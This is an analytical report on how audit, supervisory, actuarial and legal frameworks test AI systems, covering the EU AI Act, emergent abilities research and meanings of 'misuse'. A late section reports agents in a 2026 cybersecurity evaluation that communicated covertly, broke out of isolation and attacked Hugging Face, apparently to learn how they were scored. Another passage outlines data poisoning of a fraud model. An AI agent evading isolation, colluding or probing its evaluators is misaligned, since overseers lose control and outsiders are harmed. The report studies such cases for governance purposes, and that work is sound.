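Another question concerns deliberate or reckless misuse, including by insiders. When the department announced the update, the head of its criminal division gave the example of using AI to create false approvals and documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks*.

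Asking about a human baseline would help the recruiting firm interpret its 12%. If two recruiters independently read the same applications and disagree about 10% of them, the software is doing about as well as a second recruiter would. If they disagree about only 2%, it is doing much worse.

The department also asks how a company measures the "accuracy, precision, or recall" of its data analytics models, including those it uses to catch wrongdoing. Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments, of which 50 are bribes, and a model flags 200 payments, including 40 of the bribes. Its precision is 20%, because 40 of the 200 flagged payments are bribes, and its recall is 80%, because it found 40 of the 50 bribes. A model that flagged nothing would still be 99.5% accurate, so accuracy alone could make a useless model look excellent.

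The department describes its questions as "neither a checklist nor a formula" and may give a company credit for a good programme that failed to prevent an offence. A company could write tidy answers and change nothing, but it would struggle to say how quickly it corrects bad decisions if it had never looked for any. Answering these questions brings a compliance officer closer to testing than the register does. But the questions are about crime, and wrongly rejecting 360 suitable applicants isn't normally a crime.

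In March 2026 the Justice Department issued a single corporate enforcement policy for all its divisions except antitrust, according to Kelley Drye's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). A company can therefore expect more consistent treatment whichever of these divisions investigates it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU published its AI Act in July 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI and attaches heavy duties to others that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples of high-risk uses. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name. Organisations that use an AI system in their own work, such as a recruiting firm that uses CV-sorting software, are deployers and have fewer duties.

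The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the text of the main duties on deployers of high-risk systems. The table shows how the firm's compliance officer might turn these duties into a register, with examples of who would be responsible for each one and what would prove it had been met.

| Duty under Article 26 | Owner | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Use the system according to the provider's instructions | Head of recruitment | Written procedure, record of settings |
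| Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it | Head of personnel | Training records, list of scores they overruled |
| Make sure that input data under the firm's control are relevant and sufficiently representative | Recruitment analyst | Comparison of the data with the people who apply |
| Monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it presents a risk | Head of recruitment | Monthly samples, incident reports |
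| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | IT manager | Retention settings, a test retrieval |
| Tell applicants that the firm uses the system | Legal department | Text of the notice, date it appeared |

Some of these duties go beyond the GDPR. The firm must inform applicants even when a system only assists a decision, so it cannot avoid this duty by having a recruiter make the final choice. But Article 26 sets no maximum error rate for deployers, so even if the firm filled in every row, 12% of its rejections could still be wrong. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short for an applicant who learns of a problem a year later.

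Article 26 relies partly on other professions' work. A bank is treated as meeting the monitoring duty if it complies with the governance rules in EU financial services law, and deployers must use the provider's information in their GDPR impact assessments. A separate article requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, but not from ordinary private employers.

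The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and changed the work of compliance officers in several ways.

The largest change delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply had missed their deadlines, and by October only one had appeared. An officer who equates risk with legal duty would see much of the risk of using recruitment software as postponed to late 2027, although the software treats applicants no differently in the meantime. The GDPR and discrimination law still apply.

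The EU also softened the duty on AI literacy. Deployers originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The EU's stated aim in 2026 was to require them to take measures to support that understanding instead. A compliance officer can prove this with a record of the courses on offer, but that record is weak evidence that staff learned anything.

A third change makes it easier to test for proxy discrimination, a test that requires data on the protected trait. The Act's exception for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. The EU extended it to deployers and to other AI systems, if using the data is strictly necessary and the same safeguards apply. The recruiting firm may therefore be able to use data on ethnicity to check whether its software disadvantages a group.

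Deployers that have to assess fundamental rights may reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments. This saves time, but the reused text may not address rights other than data protection.

The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argued that the EU had only gained more time.

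A recruiter who asks a general chatbot to rank CVs could take on a provider's duties under the EU AI Act without the information needed to carry them out. The Act gives those duties to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider normally has to hand over technical documents and help with compliance, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

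### Harms without a rule of their own

The AI Act originally banned eight practices. The list did not include "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nudes. A compliance officer who checked it in 2025 would have found no ban on these apps, despite the harm they did to victims. The EU added an explicit ban in 2026, which took effect on 2 December.

A lawyer would reply that the officer had been reading too narrowly. The EU noted in 2026 that making such images may also break criminal law, and that victims keep their rights under national laws on privacy, dignity and the use of their image. The new ban works partly like a general duty of care. It applies to providers who intend their systems to make these images, and also to those who lack reasonable and adequate safeguards when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. What is adequate depends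 on the state of the art, so a provider has to keep reassessing its safeguards.

Tribunals and regulators have applied general law to other AI harms in the same way. In February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about claiming a bereavement discount. The tribunal did not need a law on chatbots to find that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, using its general power over unfair business practices, settled a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

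The EU's 2024 product liability directive counts software as a product and does not require an injured person to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The AI Act leaves consumer protection and product safety law in place, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A competent compliance officer would therefore include these general duties in the register.

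This is a strong reply, but general duties are harder to manage than specific ones. An officer can assign "keep logs for six months" to the IT manager, but "take reasonable care" has no obvious owner or standard form of proof. Courts usually decide what reasonable care required only after someone has suffered harm and sued. The person suing must know that AI was involved and show what it did. The European Commission considers existing law "insufficient" for AI partly because it is often impossible to find out why a system made a decision, and therefore whether it treated someone unfairly. Product liability also covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury and property damage, so it would not help a rejected job applicant.

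Some harms may fall outside even the general duties. Suppose 20 employers in a region buy the same screening software, which gives low scores to people who have changed occupation twice. Each employer rejects 60% of applicants. If the employers chose independently and at random, about one in 27,000 people who applied to all of them would be rejected every time. With the same software and cut-off, 60% would. Human recruiters agree with one another far more than they would by chance, so the real difference would be smaller, but people who had changed occupation twice could still be rejected by every employer.

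A bias audit like the one New York City requires for some hiring software compares applicants by sex and ethnicity, and might find nothing wrong. Twenty employers may each lawfully prefer steady careers, and each could have a complete impact assessment and a recruiter who reviews the scores carefully. None has a duty to find out which software the others use.

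## Abilities outside a system's intended purpose

Auditors, banking supervisors, actuaries and compliance officers look for different faults in an AI system, but nearly all of their tests start from its intended purpose, the use an organisation builds or buys it for. In 2017 the IIA told internal auditors to consider whether testing ensured that "results reflect the original objective", and it repeated this in 2023. In its 2024 checklist, the IIA asked for tests of whether AI works as intended, before and after launch. Bank validation, the British actuaries' fitness-for-purpose standard, the EU AI Act's high-risk classes and American prosecutors' questions about AI also depend on a system's purpose.

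A purpose gives the tester a standard, but it also limits what the tester looks at, which leads to the following argument:

1. Each profession tests an AI system against a purpose that some organisation has set for it.
2. Such a test examines only the abilities that the purpose calls on.
3. A general-purpose model has abilities that the purpose does not call on.
4. A general-purpose model can therefore pass every test while some of its abilities go unexamined.

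Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise complaint letters. Staff check 500 summaries and find 490 accurate, which is good evidence of how well the model summarises. The same model can also write program code, translate Polish and give confident tax advice. The check provides no evidence about those abilities, because none of the 500 letters called for them and a model without them could have scored the same.

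The argument alone does not show that the unexamined abilities are dangerous or that the professions tested badly. Either conclusion also requires the claim that abilities outside a system's intended purpose can affect what the system does and cause harm. Most objections to the argument are objections to this further claim.

The bank could try to avoid the problem by declaring a broader purpose, such as "helping staff with their work". Every ability would then fall inside the purpose, but a tester could no longer tell a pass from a fail. Accountants would call such a broad purpose an unsuitable criterion.

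### What makes an ability emergent

An emergent capability is an ability that appears in a trained model without anyone having specified or predicted it. The builders of a loan-scoring model specify its ability by training it only to predict default. The builders of a language model mainly train it to predict the next piece of text, so if it learns to add numbers, that ability is a by-product. Whether anyone predicted the by-product depends on what people knew at the time, because once one model could add, people would expect its successor to add too.

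Most abilities outside a system's purpose are not emergent. An ability is emergent if the developer and other researchers did not expect it, and outside the system's purpose if the organisation using the system did not intend to use it. For example, translation is outside the purpose of a system used to summarise complaints in English, but people now expect language models to translate. An ability that surprises the developer will usually be outside the organisation's purpose too, because nobody plans to use an ability they do not know about.

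Many AI researchers use a narrower definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), published five months before ChatGPT's release. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues plotted the performance of several families of language models against the computation used to train them. On dozens of tasks, performance stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. OpenAI's GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion.

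Even experts found it hard to predict what larger models would be able to do. GPT-3's largest version, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of word meanings in context. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of broadly the same design with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance.

A model's size did not reliably predict its abilities either. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice as large did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data or differences in design might explain the gap.

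Some abilities appeared only when people found a better way to prompt a model. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps improved its answers to mathematical word problems, but only in models with around 100 billion parameters. A company that already had such a model could have gained this ability as soon as an employee learned the technique. Because this required no update, the company's IT auditors would have found no sign of it in the record of changes.

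### Sudden jumps and strict marking

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the apparent jumps in models' abilities came from how researchers scored the answers. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, a model can improve steadily for a long time before its score moves.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), for example, report in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right. If each answer has three digits and a model has the same independent chance, *p*, of getting each digit right, its chance of a fully correct answer is *p*³. On that assumption, the three models got about 22%, 43% and 93% of individual digits right. The apparent jump in ability between 13 and 175 billion parameters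 could therefore be steady improvement as the model grew thirteenfold.

Schaeffer and colleagues put this in general form. They assume that a model's error on each token, a small unit of text such as a digit, falls smoothly as the model grows:

- Chance of getting one token right: *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α)
- Chance of getting a whole answer of *L* tokens right: about *p*^*L*
- Average number of wrong tokens: about *L*(1 − *p*)

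Here *N* is the number of parameters, and *c* and α are constants, with α below zero. As *N* grows, the number of wrong tokens falls gradually, but the chance of a perfect answer stays near zero and then climbs steeply. The climb looks sharper for longer answers. Small tests exaggerate the effect, since a model that gets 1% of sums right has a 60% chance of scoring zero on a test of 50 sums.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested in three ways whether the seemingly sudden appearance of abilities in larger models results from how researchers measure performance. First, it rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, and the jumps became smooth curves. With more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance under the stricter right-or-wrong marking. Second, it examined BIG-Bench, a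 collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, neither of which gives partial credit. Third, it produced apparent emergent abilities in image-processing models by choosing a strict enough measure. The paper concluded that some reported emergent abilities appeared to be mirages, though language models might still have emergent abilities.

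Strict marking is sometimes appropriate, though, because a payment sent to an account number with one wrong digit can go to the wrong person. Berti and colleagues make a similar objection with the sum 4,237 + 5,487 = 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but is out by 7,000. A jump in scores can therefore be an artefact of the measure and still match what the user experiences.

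### What later research found

Later research supports parts of both positions. In a 2024 study that Berti and colleagues review, Du and colleagues trained models of three sizes and still found jumps on two exam-style benchmarks when they used smoother measures. The jumps came once the models' overall training error fell below a threshold. In 2025 Gu and colleagues mixed a small set of made-up biographies into a large body of web text. If the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, the model learned almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. This threshold also appeared under a smooth measure.

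In 2025, Sun and Wang compared more than 5,700 publicly available models on twelve benchmarks. They found that performance changed gradually as model size increased, with no sharp jump on any benchmark, and that gains levelled off or reversed at larger sizes.

A 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues suggests how both sides could be right. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on simple artificial tasks, changing only the randomness in training. Near the critical size, some models learned the task and others failed, with few in between, but the proportion that succeeded rose smoothly with size. A researcher who trained one model at each size could therefore see either a sharp jump or a smooth curve by chance.

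This finding is uncomfortable for anyone who tests AI systems, because it means that two models built the same way can differ in what they can do. The evidence comes mainly from small models and partly retrained versions of larger ones, so it may not apply to commercial systems.

Some tasks are also impossible for small models under any marking scheme. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, the successive stages through which it processes text. This rules out the claim that all emergent abilities are a mirage, which Schaeffer and colleagues had not made. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Marking probably explains many of the 2022 examples, but not every jump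 that researchers have found since.

### If the jumps are a mirage

Even if strict marking explains every sudden jump in ability, the argument about purposes still stands, because it depends on how many things a model can do and not on how suddenly it learned them. Wei and colleagues note that GPT-3 outperformed specialised systems on two question-answering tests, and that its scores on such tests had risen smoothly and predictably with model size. If a model gradually acquires a hundred abilities, a test of one of them still leaves 99 unexamined.

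Schaeffer and colleagues argue that abilities grow smoothly as models get larger. If they are right, a developer who measures abilities finely in small models can forecast what larger ones will do. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend smooth measures for this reason. Developers who left an ability unexamined would then have a much weaker excuse if they said that nobody could have seen it coming.

But forecasting an ability requires choosing a task to measure, and Wei and colleagues wrote that "we likely do not know the full scope" of what language models can do when given a few examples. The bank with the complaint letters usually cannot plot how performance changes with model size, since it has only the finished model and not the smaller ones that came before.

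The bank also cannot rely on a general score. Berti and colleagues describe two versions of one model, further trained on Basque and other languages, that predicted text in the new language almost equally well but differed by up to seven percentage points on tests of what they could do in that language.

If Wei and colleagues are right instead, the bank may learn little about this year's larger model from tests of last year's smaller one. In either case, it should test again whenever the supplier changes the model.

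### The IIA's four types of AI

A classification that the IIA printed in 2017, and again with changes in 2024, shows how a profession could overlook the range of a system's abilities. In 2017 the IIA took it from Arend Hintze, a professor of biology and computer science at Michigan State University:

- Reactive machines respond to the same situation in the same way every time, like a chess computer.
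- Limited memory machines can use the recent past but do not store it. The example is a self-driving car that changes lanes because it noticed an obstacle a moment ago.
- Theory of mind machines would understand that others have thoughts, feelings and expectations.
- Self-aware machines would also know their own internal states.

The IIA wrote that most smart machines of the day were reactive or had limited memory, and that research would lead to practical uses of theory of mind and self-aware machines. It compared how three kinds of car would respond to a pedestrian stepping in front of them, and commented "Wow." A limited memory car would avoid the pedestrian as an obstacle, a theory of mind car would understand that the pedestrian expects it to stop, and a self-aware car would stop because it would want the same in the pedestrian's place.

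In 2024 the IIA attributed the four types of AI to IBM and called theory of mind and self-aware AI strictly theoretical. It classified generative AI, including ChatGPT, as limited memory, which required changing the definition of that type. In 2017 it had described limited memory machines as unable to learn from past experience, but in 2024 it said their distinguishing feature was the ability to learn and improve from large sets of data.

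The four types rank machines by how closely they resemble a mind, which has little to do with how many tasks a machine can perform. A bank's chatbot that handles only routine account questions has limited memory, and so does ChatGPT, which can do thousands of tasks that nobody listed in advance. The classification therefore gives an auditor no reason to test the two systems differently.

The IIA mistakenly tied generality to self-aware AI, which it called the type most closely related to recent talk of artificial general intelligence. An auditor could easily conclude that general ability was as theoretical as machine consciousness. ISACA's *An Auditor's Guide to AI Models* made a similar connection in 2025. It described the AI in wide use as narrow, "programmed to do one specific thing really well", and said that general intelligence would operate on a "theory of mind". By then office workers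 had been using general-purpose chatbots for more than two years. "Programmed" is also a poor description of a language model, since nobody wrote instructions for most of what it does.

The classification also affected how the IIA thought about opacity. In 2017 it expected algorithms to become harder to understand as organisations moved to theory of mind and self-aware AI, which it described as machines that learn on their own or communicate with each other. When the IIA restated this passage in 2023, it replaced the two types with the phrase "new AI technologies" and credited the framework with anticipating generative AI. The framework partly deserves this credit, because systems that learn did become harder to understand. But in 2017 the IIA had expected the problem to come from machines with something like a mind, and the systems that arrived were notable for the breadth of their abilities.

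The classification is background material, and the IIA's audit steps do not depend on it. Under the 2024 checklist, organisations should report unintended or negative results and have a process for recording new or emerging risks. Those steps would pick up an unplanned ability once somebody had noticed its effects, but the checklist does not include a step for the auditor to look for one.

The IIA's research foundation saw the breadth of these tools as an opportunity. In 2024 it told IIA members that the ways generative AI could benefit a business were "limited only by the imagination of executives". An auditor might also have asked how to test a system with so many uses.

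### One bank, two systems

The difference between a narrow and a general system is easiest to see in an organisation that has both, such as a bank that runs a loan-scoring model and also lets its staff use a general-purpose assistant for any part of their work. The table applies the four professions' questions to each system.

| Question | Loan-scoring model | General-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|
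| Auditors: who can change it, and does a log show what it did? | Named staff can change it, and every score has a record | In part: the bank can log requests, but the supplier can change the model |
| Auditors: do results reflect the original objective? | A comparison of scores with defaults will tell | No answer: staff set a new objective with each request |
| Supervisors: how do its outputs compare with what later happened? | A back-test measures the error | No answer for most requests: a draft letter forecasts nothing |
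| Supervisors: has anyone extended it beyond its approved use? | The bank can list the loans it scores | No answer: the bank approved no particular use |
| Actuaries: does the professional relying on it understand its limits? | Largely, after testing how each input affects the score | In part: a user can check one answer but cannot list the limits |
| Actuaries: does it disadvantage a group through proxies? | Measurable, if the bank has data on the group | No answer until somebody names a decision |
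| Lawyers: which duties follow from its purpose? | Those for credit scoring, a high-risk use in the EU | No answer: correcting spelling and ranking job applicants bring different duties |
| Lawyers: which personal data does it use, and is that lawful? | It uses a fixed list of facts, which a lawyer can review | In part: it depends on what staff type |

American examiners would not apply the federal model risk guidance to the assistant anyway, since the 2026 revision excludes generative AI.

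Once the bank names a task, it can answer all eight questions, including those marked "no answer". If it approves the assistant for summarising complaints, for example, it can choose a tolerable error rate, check the summaries and work out which laws apply. The answers may all be satisfactory.

None of the eight questions covers what else the system can do. The loan-scoring model can do almost nothing else, because it takes in a fixed set of facts and returns a number. It may carry unwanted information, such as a proxy for ethnicity, but a validator can find that in the scores. No one has a complete list of the assistant's abilities, not even the company that trained it.

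### When somebody extends the use

The professions had arguably considered abilities outside a system's intended purpose. The 2011 American guidance on model risk told banks to verify that any extension of a model beyond its original scope was valid. The IIA's process for requesting AI and the EU AI Act's rule on changing a system's purpose also cover extensions.

These rules work well when someone has to decide to extend a model's use. If a bank wants to use its mortgage model for car loans, somebody has to propose it, and validators can re-examine the model before the bank lends any money. An employee can extend an assistant's use just by typing a new kind of request. If 500 employees each do this once a month, the bank has 6,000 extensions a year, and hardly anyone will fill in a form before each one.

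The bank can at least read the logs. If 2% of requests fall outside the approved uses, an auditor who reads 60 at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one. If only one request in a thousand does, the chance is about 6%. Sampling would therefore reveal common unapproved uses and probably miss rare ones, but it takes little effort, and no one has to know the model's abilities in advance.

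### What the professions could have known

Before 2022, most organisations used narrow AI systems. Testing a fraud detector or a loan-scoring model against its purpose covers nearly everything it can do. Auditors and supervisors who wrote guidance in 2011 or 2017 were describing the systems then in use, and it is hard to fault them for that. That defence is weaker for guidance written after ChatGPT's release. The IIA's 2024 framework cites a 2023 McKinsey survey in which 22% of respondents said they regularly used generative AI.

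In June 2016, more than a year before the IIA's first paper on AI, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described how a system can do harm while pursuing the goal its designers gave it. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, or switch off its camera so that it sees no mess. The paper dealt more with unwanted behaviour than with unplanned abilities, and was written for machine-learning researchers. An internal auditor who read it in 2017 would have learned about this kind of harm, but would have found few steps to use in a payroll audit.

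In a 2022 paper on emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues warned that risks, like abilities, could emerge in larger models without anyone having trained for them. Their examples included inadvertent deception and harmful content. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a risk management framework for AI. Its list of ways AI differs from ordinary software includes the difficulty of predicting failures that arise from emergent properties of large pre-trained models. The IIA's 2024 framework recommends the NIST framework to auditors, so those who followed the recommendation would have come across the idea.

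### Whose job it is to know

Many people would say that the developer is responsible for finding out what a model can do. A company that buys a lorry does not crash-test it, and a bank that buys an AI assistant cannot reasonably test it for thousands of abilities. The developer can test once for all its customers, and it has the smaller models and training records needed to forecast a model's abilities. EU law partly reflects this view, since it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find.

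This is a good reason to divide the work, but the lorry buyer relies on more than the manufacturer's word. In 2023 the professions' methods had barely reached the developers. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) reported that, judging from public information, the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence did not seem to have internal audit teams. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 86% agreed that they should. Frontier AI developers have since done much more testing of dangerous abilities, but they cannot know what each customer will connect to a model. The ability to imitate a finance director's writing style, for example, matters far more in a system that can send email from the finance department than in a chat window.

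When a system only writes text for a person to read, an ability outside its intended purpose mostly does no harm until somebody uses it, leaving aside people who set out to do harm. This is less true of agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal and can use abilities that the organisation considers unrelated to their task.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running AI agents through a cybersecurity evaluation when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* the following month. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluators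 scored them.

The evaluators were testing cybersecurity skills and presumably expected to find some, so the case does not show an unknown ability appearing. The target and the cooperation fell outside the task. A rule about extending a model's use would not have helped, because nobody decided to extend anything. OpenAI had built the agents and was studying what they could do, so it was not a customer with limited knowledge of the model.

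Access controls are the professions' best protection here because they can limit what a system does even when no one knows all its abilities. An agent with no route to the outside world cannot attack anyone, whatever its skills. But keeping the agents apart was also an access control, and it failed. Whether a control is strong enough depends partly on the abilities of the system it restricts, so an auditor who has not examined those abilities cannot be sure the control will work.

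## The different meanings of misuse

Auditors, banking supervisors and compliance lawyers wrote about misuse, but they usually meant something different from what AI safety researchers mean by it. A bank examiner who worries about misuse is typically thinking of a loan officer who relies on the wrong model. A safety researcher is more likely to be thinking of people who would do harm with abilities the system's owner never planned to use, such as a criminal who asks a chatbot for help with a fraud or a terrorist who asks it about a virus.

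The word "misuse" covers at least four problems. An insurer with a model that estimates repair costs and a chatbot on its website could run into all of them.

### Four problems for one insurer

Misapplication means using a system in good faith for a purpose it does not suit. The Federal Reserve meant this when it wrote of "misused" models in 2011. At the insurer, a clerk might value damage to vintage cars with a model trained on family cars. Managers can respond by restricting what the model is used for or by checking its results against another method. Crisanto and colleagues still used the word this way in 2024, when they warned that people who overestimate AI systems may misuse them "beyond their capabilities". They thought generative AI made this more likely, because people may wrongly assume that a system that talks like a person also thinks like one.

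Misuse can also mean an attack on the organisation's own system. In 2017 the IIA told internal auditors that protecting AI from "outside, malevolent forces" was critical to success, and asked them to give assurance on how ready the organisation was for a cyberattack. In 2023 the IIA added data poisoning, in which "bad actors" tamper with the data that train a language model. A gang could do something similar to the insurer's fraud model by submitting hundreds of small, genuine claims from one garage. The next version of the model would learn to treat that garage's claims as low-risk, and the gang could then submit large false ones. Crisanto and colleagues also described theft, in which someone queries a model enough times to build a working copy.

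In 2024, American prosecutors were most clearly concerned with misuse by insiders. The U.S. Department of Justice asks how a company limits "deliberate or reckless misuse of technologies, including by company insiders". This wording also covers outsiders. Reckless misuse includes people who mean no harm but ignore an obvious danger, such as a manager who lets an untested model approve payments. An example of deliberate misuse is a claims handler who generates photographs of damaged cars that do not exist and pays the claims to a friend.

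The remaining problem is malicious use against outsiders. A fraudster with no connection to the insurer uses the chatbot on its website to write messages to pensioners that appear to come from their pension scheme. Nobody has broken into the chatbot, no employee has done anything wrong, and the messages are well written. This is usually what AI safety researchers mean by misuse, though they often have much worse outcomes in mind.

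### The 2018 report on malicious use

Researchers had described this problem at length before most professional guidance on AI existed. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) drew on a February 2017 workshop at Oxford of specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors worked at universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, a digital rights group and a security company.

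*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. This covers attacks on AI systems as well as the use of AI to harm others. The report also applied the word "misuse" to accidents, remarking that earlier work had paid more attention to "unintentional forms of AI misuse such as algorithmic bias".

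*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, allowing more people to attack more targets more often. It also predicted attacks that would be impractical for humans, and attacks that would be better aimed and harder to trace. Much of this follows from AI doing labour that attackers would otherwise have to do themselves. Suppose a fraudster can either send 10,000 copies of a generic email, with a success rate of 0.1%, or spend a week researching 40 people and writing to each personally, with a success rate of 5%. The fraudster would get ten victims from the generic email and two from the personal ones. If software can do the research and writing at the same success rate, the fraudster can send 10,000 personal emails and get 500.

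Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within five years. They predicted that criminals would use synthetic speech to impersonate people. In a 2024 survey by the Reinsurance Group of America, cited by Crisanto and colleagues, 48% of insurers had suffered AI-related fraud such as falsified medical or death records, faked video or cloned voices.

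The 2018 recommendations included borrowing methods from computer security, such as red teaming, in which a friendly team plays the attacker. Red teaming would have suited auditors because it doesn't depend on a system's intended purpose. A red team would try to make the insurer's chatbot write a scam, rather than check whether it answers questions about policies correctly.

There is little sign that internal auditors took up the idea soon. In August 2023, five and a half years after the report, the IIA reviewed its AI framework and listed data breaches, plagiarism and data poisoning among the risks, but did not cite the report or discuss people using AI to harm outsiders. Brundage and colleagues had also left auditors, actuaries and compliance officers off their list of people who would need to act. The list included AI researchers and companies, legislators, civil servants, regulators (which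 include banking supervisors), security researchers and educators.

### Why a risk register misses it

Most organisations keep a risk register, a list of things that could go wrong, ranked by how likely each is and how much damage it would do. The insurer's four problems would get onto its register in different ways.

| Problem | Who loses first | What would alert the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Misapplication | Customers with low valuations, then the insurer | Complaints, or a comparison with garage bills |
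| Attack on its system | The insurer | An unusual run of claims from one garage |
| Insider misuse | The insurer | An inspector who cannot find the car |
| Malicious use against outsiders | Strangers | Possibly nothing |

Suppose the fraudster sends 5,000 messages, 1% of the pensioners respond, and each of those loses £2,000, for a total of £100,000. The insurer has paid perhaps £20 for the computing. If there is a 2% chance that anyone traces the messages to its chatbot, and lawyers and bad publicity would then cost it £50,000, its expected loss is about £1,000. Because the auditors' definition of risk is about the organisation's own objectives, a careful risk manager could record the risk as £1,000 and rank it below a routine problem such as a leaking roof.

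The insurer's performance figures wouldn't help either. They would show a visitor who asked for clear, polite letters and got them.

The insurer also has a weak incentive to act. If its chatbot refuses, the fraudster can move to another company's, so a filter that costs the insurer money may not protect any pensioners. Economists call this an externality, because the benefit of the precaution goes mostly to people other than the one who pays for it. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) make this argument about flaws in software shared by many institutions in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements. Suppose 50 banks use the same program, a hidden flaw has an expected cost of £10,000 to each, and finding it would cost £200,000. The search is worth £500,000 to the banks together, but no bank would pay for it alone.

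Often no suitable risk register exists. A fraudster who subscribes directly to a general-purpose model, or downloads one and runs it at home, is the system's only deployer, so only the developer could have considered the victims beforehand.

The insurer can still enter the risk. Its board could decide that harm to strangers counts, and score the chatbot at £100,000. But somebody has to make that decision, because ordinary risk scoring will not lead to it.

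### Malicious use enters the shared frameworks

A framework shared by many organisations can prompt the decision by putting the risk on a standard list. In July 2024 NIST, the US standards institute, issued a supplement on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the generative AI profile. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The first is easier access to information or design abilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another is lower barriers to hacking. NIST measures a risk by the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, and does not limit these to consequences for the organisation.

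Earlier official documents had raised these dangers. In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code that asked developers of advanced AI to look for weapons and hacking risks. NIST based part of its grouping of risks on an interim scientific report that the UK published in 2024. But the G7 code was for developers, and the UK report reviewed evidence. NIST wrote the profile for organisations in any industry that build or use AI, so it was arguably where malicious use entered the frameworks that an ordinary internal auditor might consult.

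NIST's Generative AI Profile did not settle what "misuse" means. It suggests a group called "Misuse by humans (or malicious use)", which includes weapons and hacking but also "human-AI configuration", NIST's term for problems such as relying too heavily on a system or becoming emotionally attached to it. The group therefore covers both a lonely person who confides in a chatbot and a person who wants its help to build a bomb. The profile's entry on information security similarly combines AI that helps attackers with attacks on AI. An auditor who reports that an organisation has "addressed misuse" under the profile could mean any of these problems.

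NIST also left out speculative risks from future systems, and reported recent studies in which language models gave would-be biological attackers little more help than a search engine did. In its view, how much AI adds to the risk depends on what is stopping attackers now. If they already have the information but lack a laboratory, better information changes little. Similarly, if the fraudster in the insurer's case could have bought equally good messages for £5, the chatbot was hardly to blame for the pensioners' losses.

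This is the best argument for leaving malicious use out of most companies' risk registers. It depends on how much the models available at the time could help malicious users, and in hacking that soon changed.

### What financial authorities said about frontier models

In September 2025 the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises finance ministers and central banks, called AI "the latest in a continuum". The IIA had said almost the same in 2017. The G7 group encouraged governments to monitor AI, work with companies and universities, and deal with emerging risks early.

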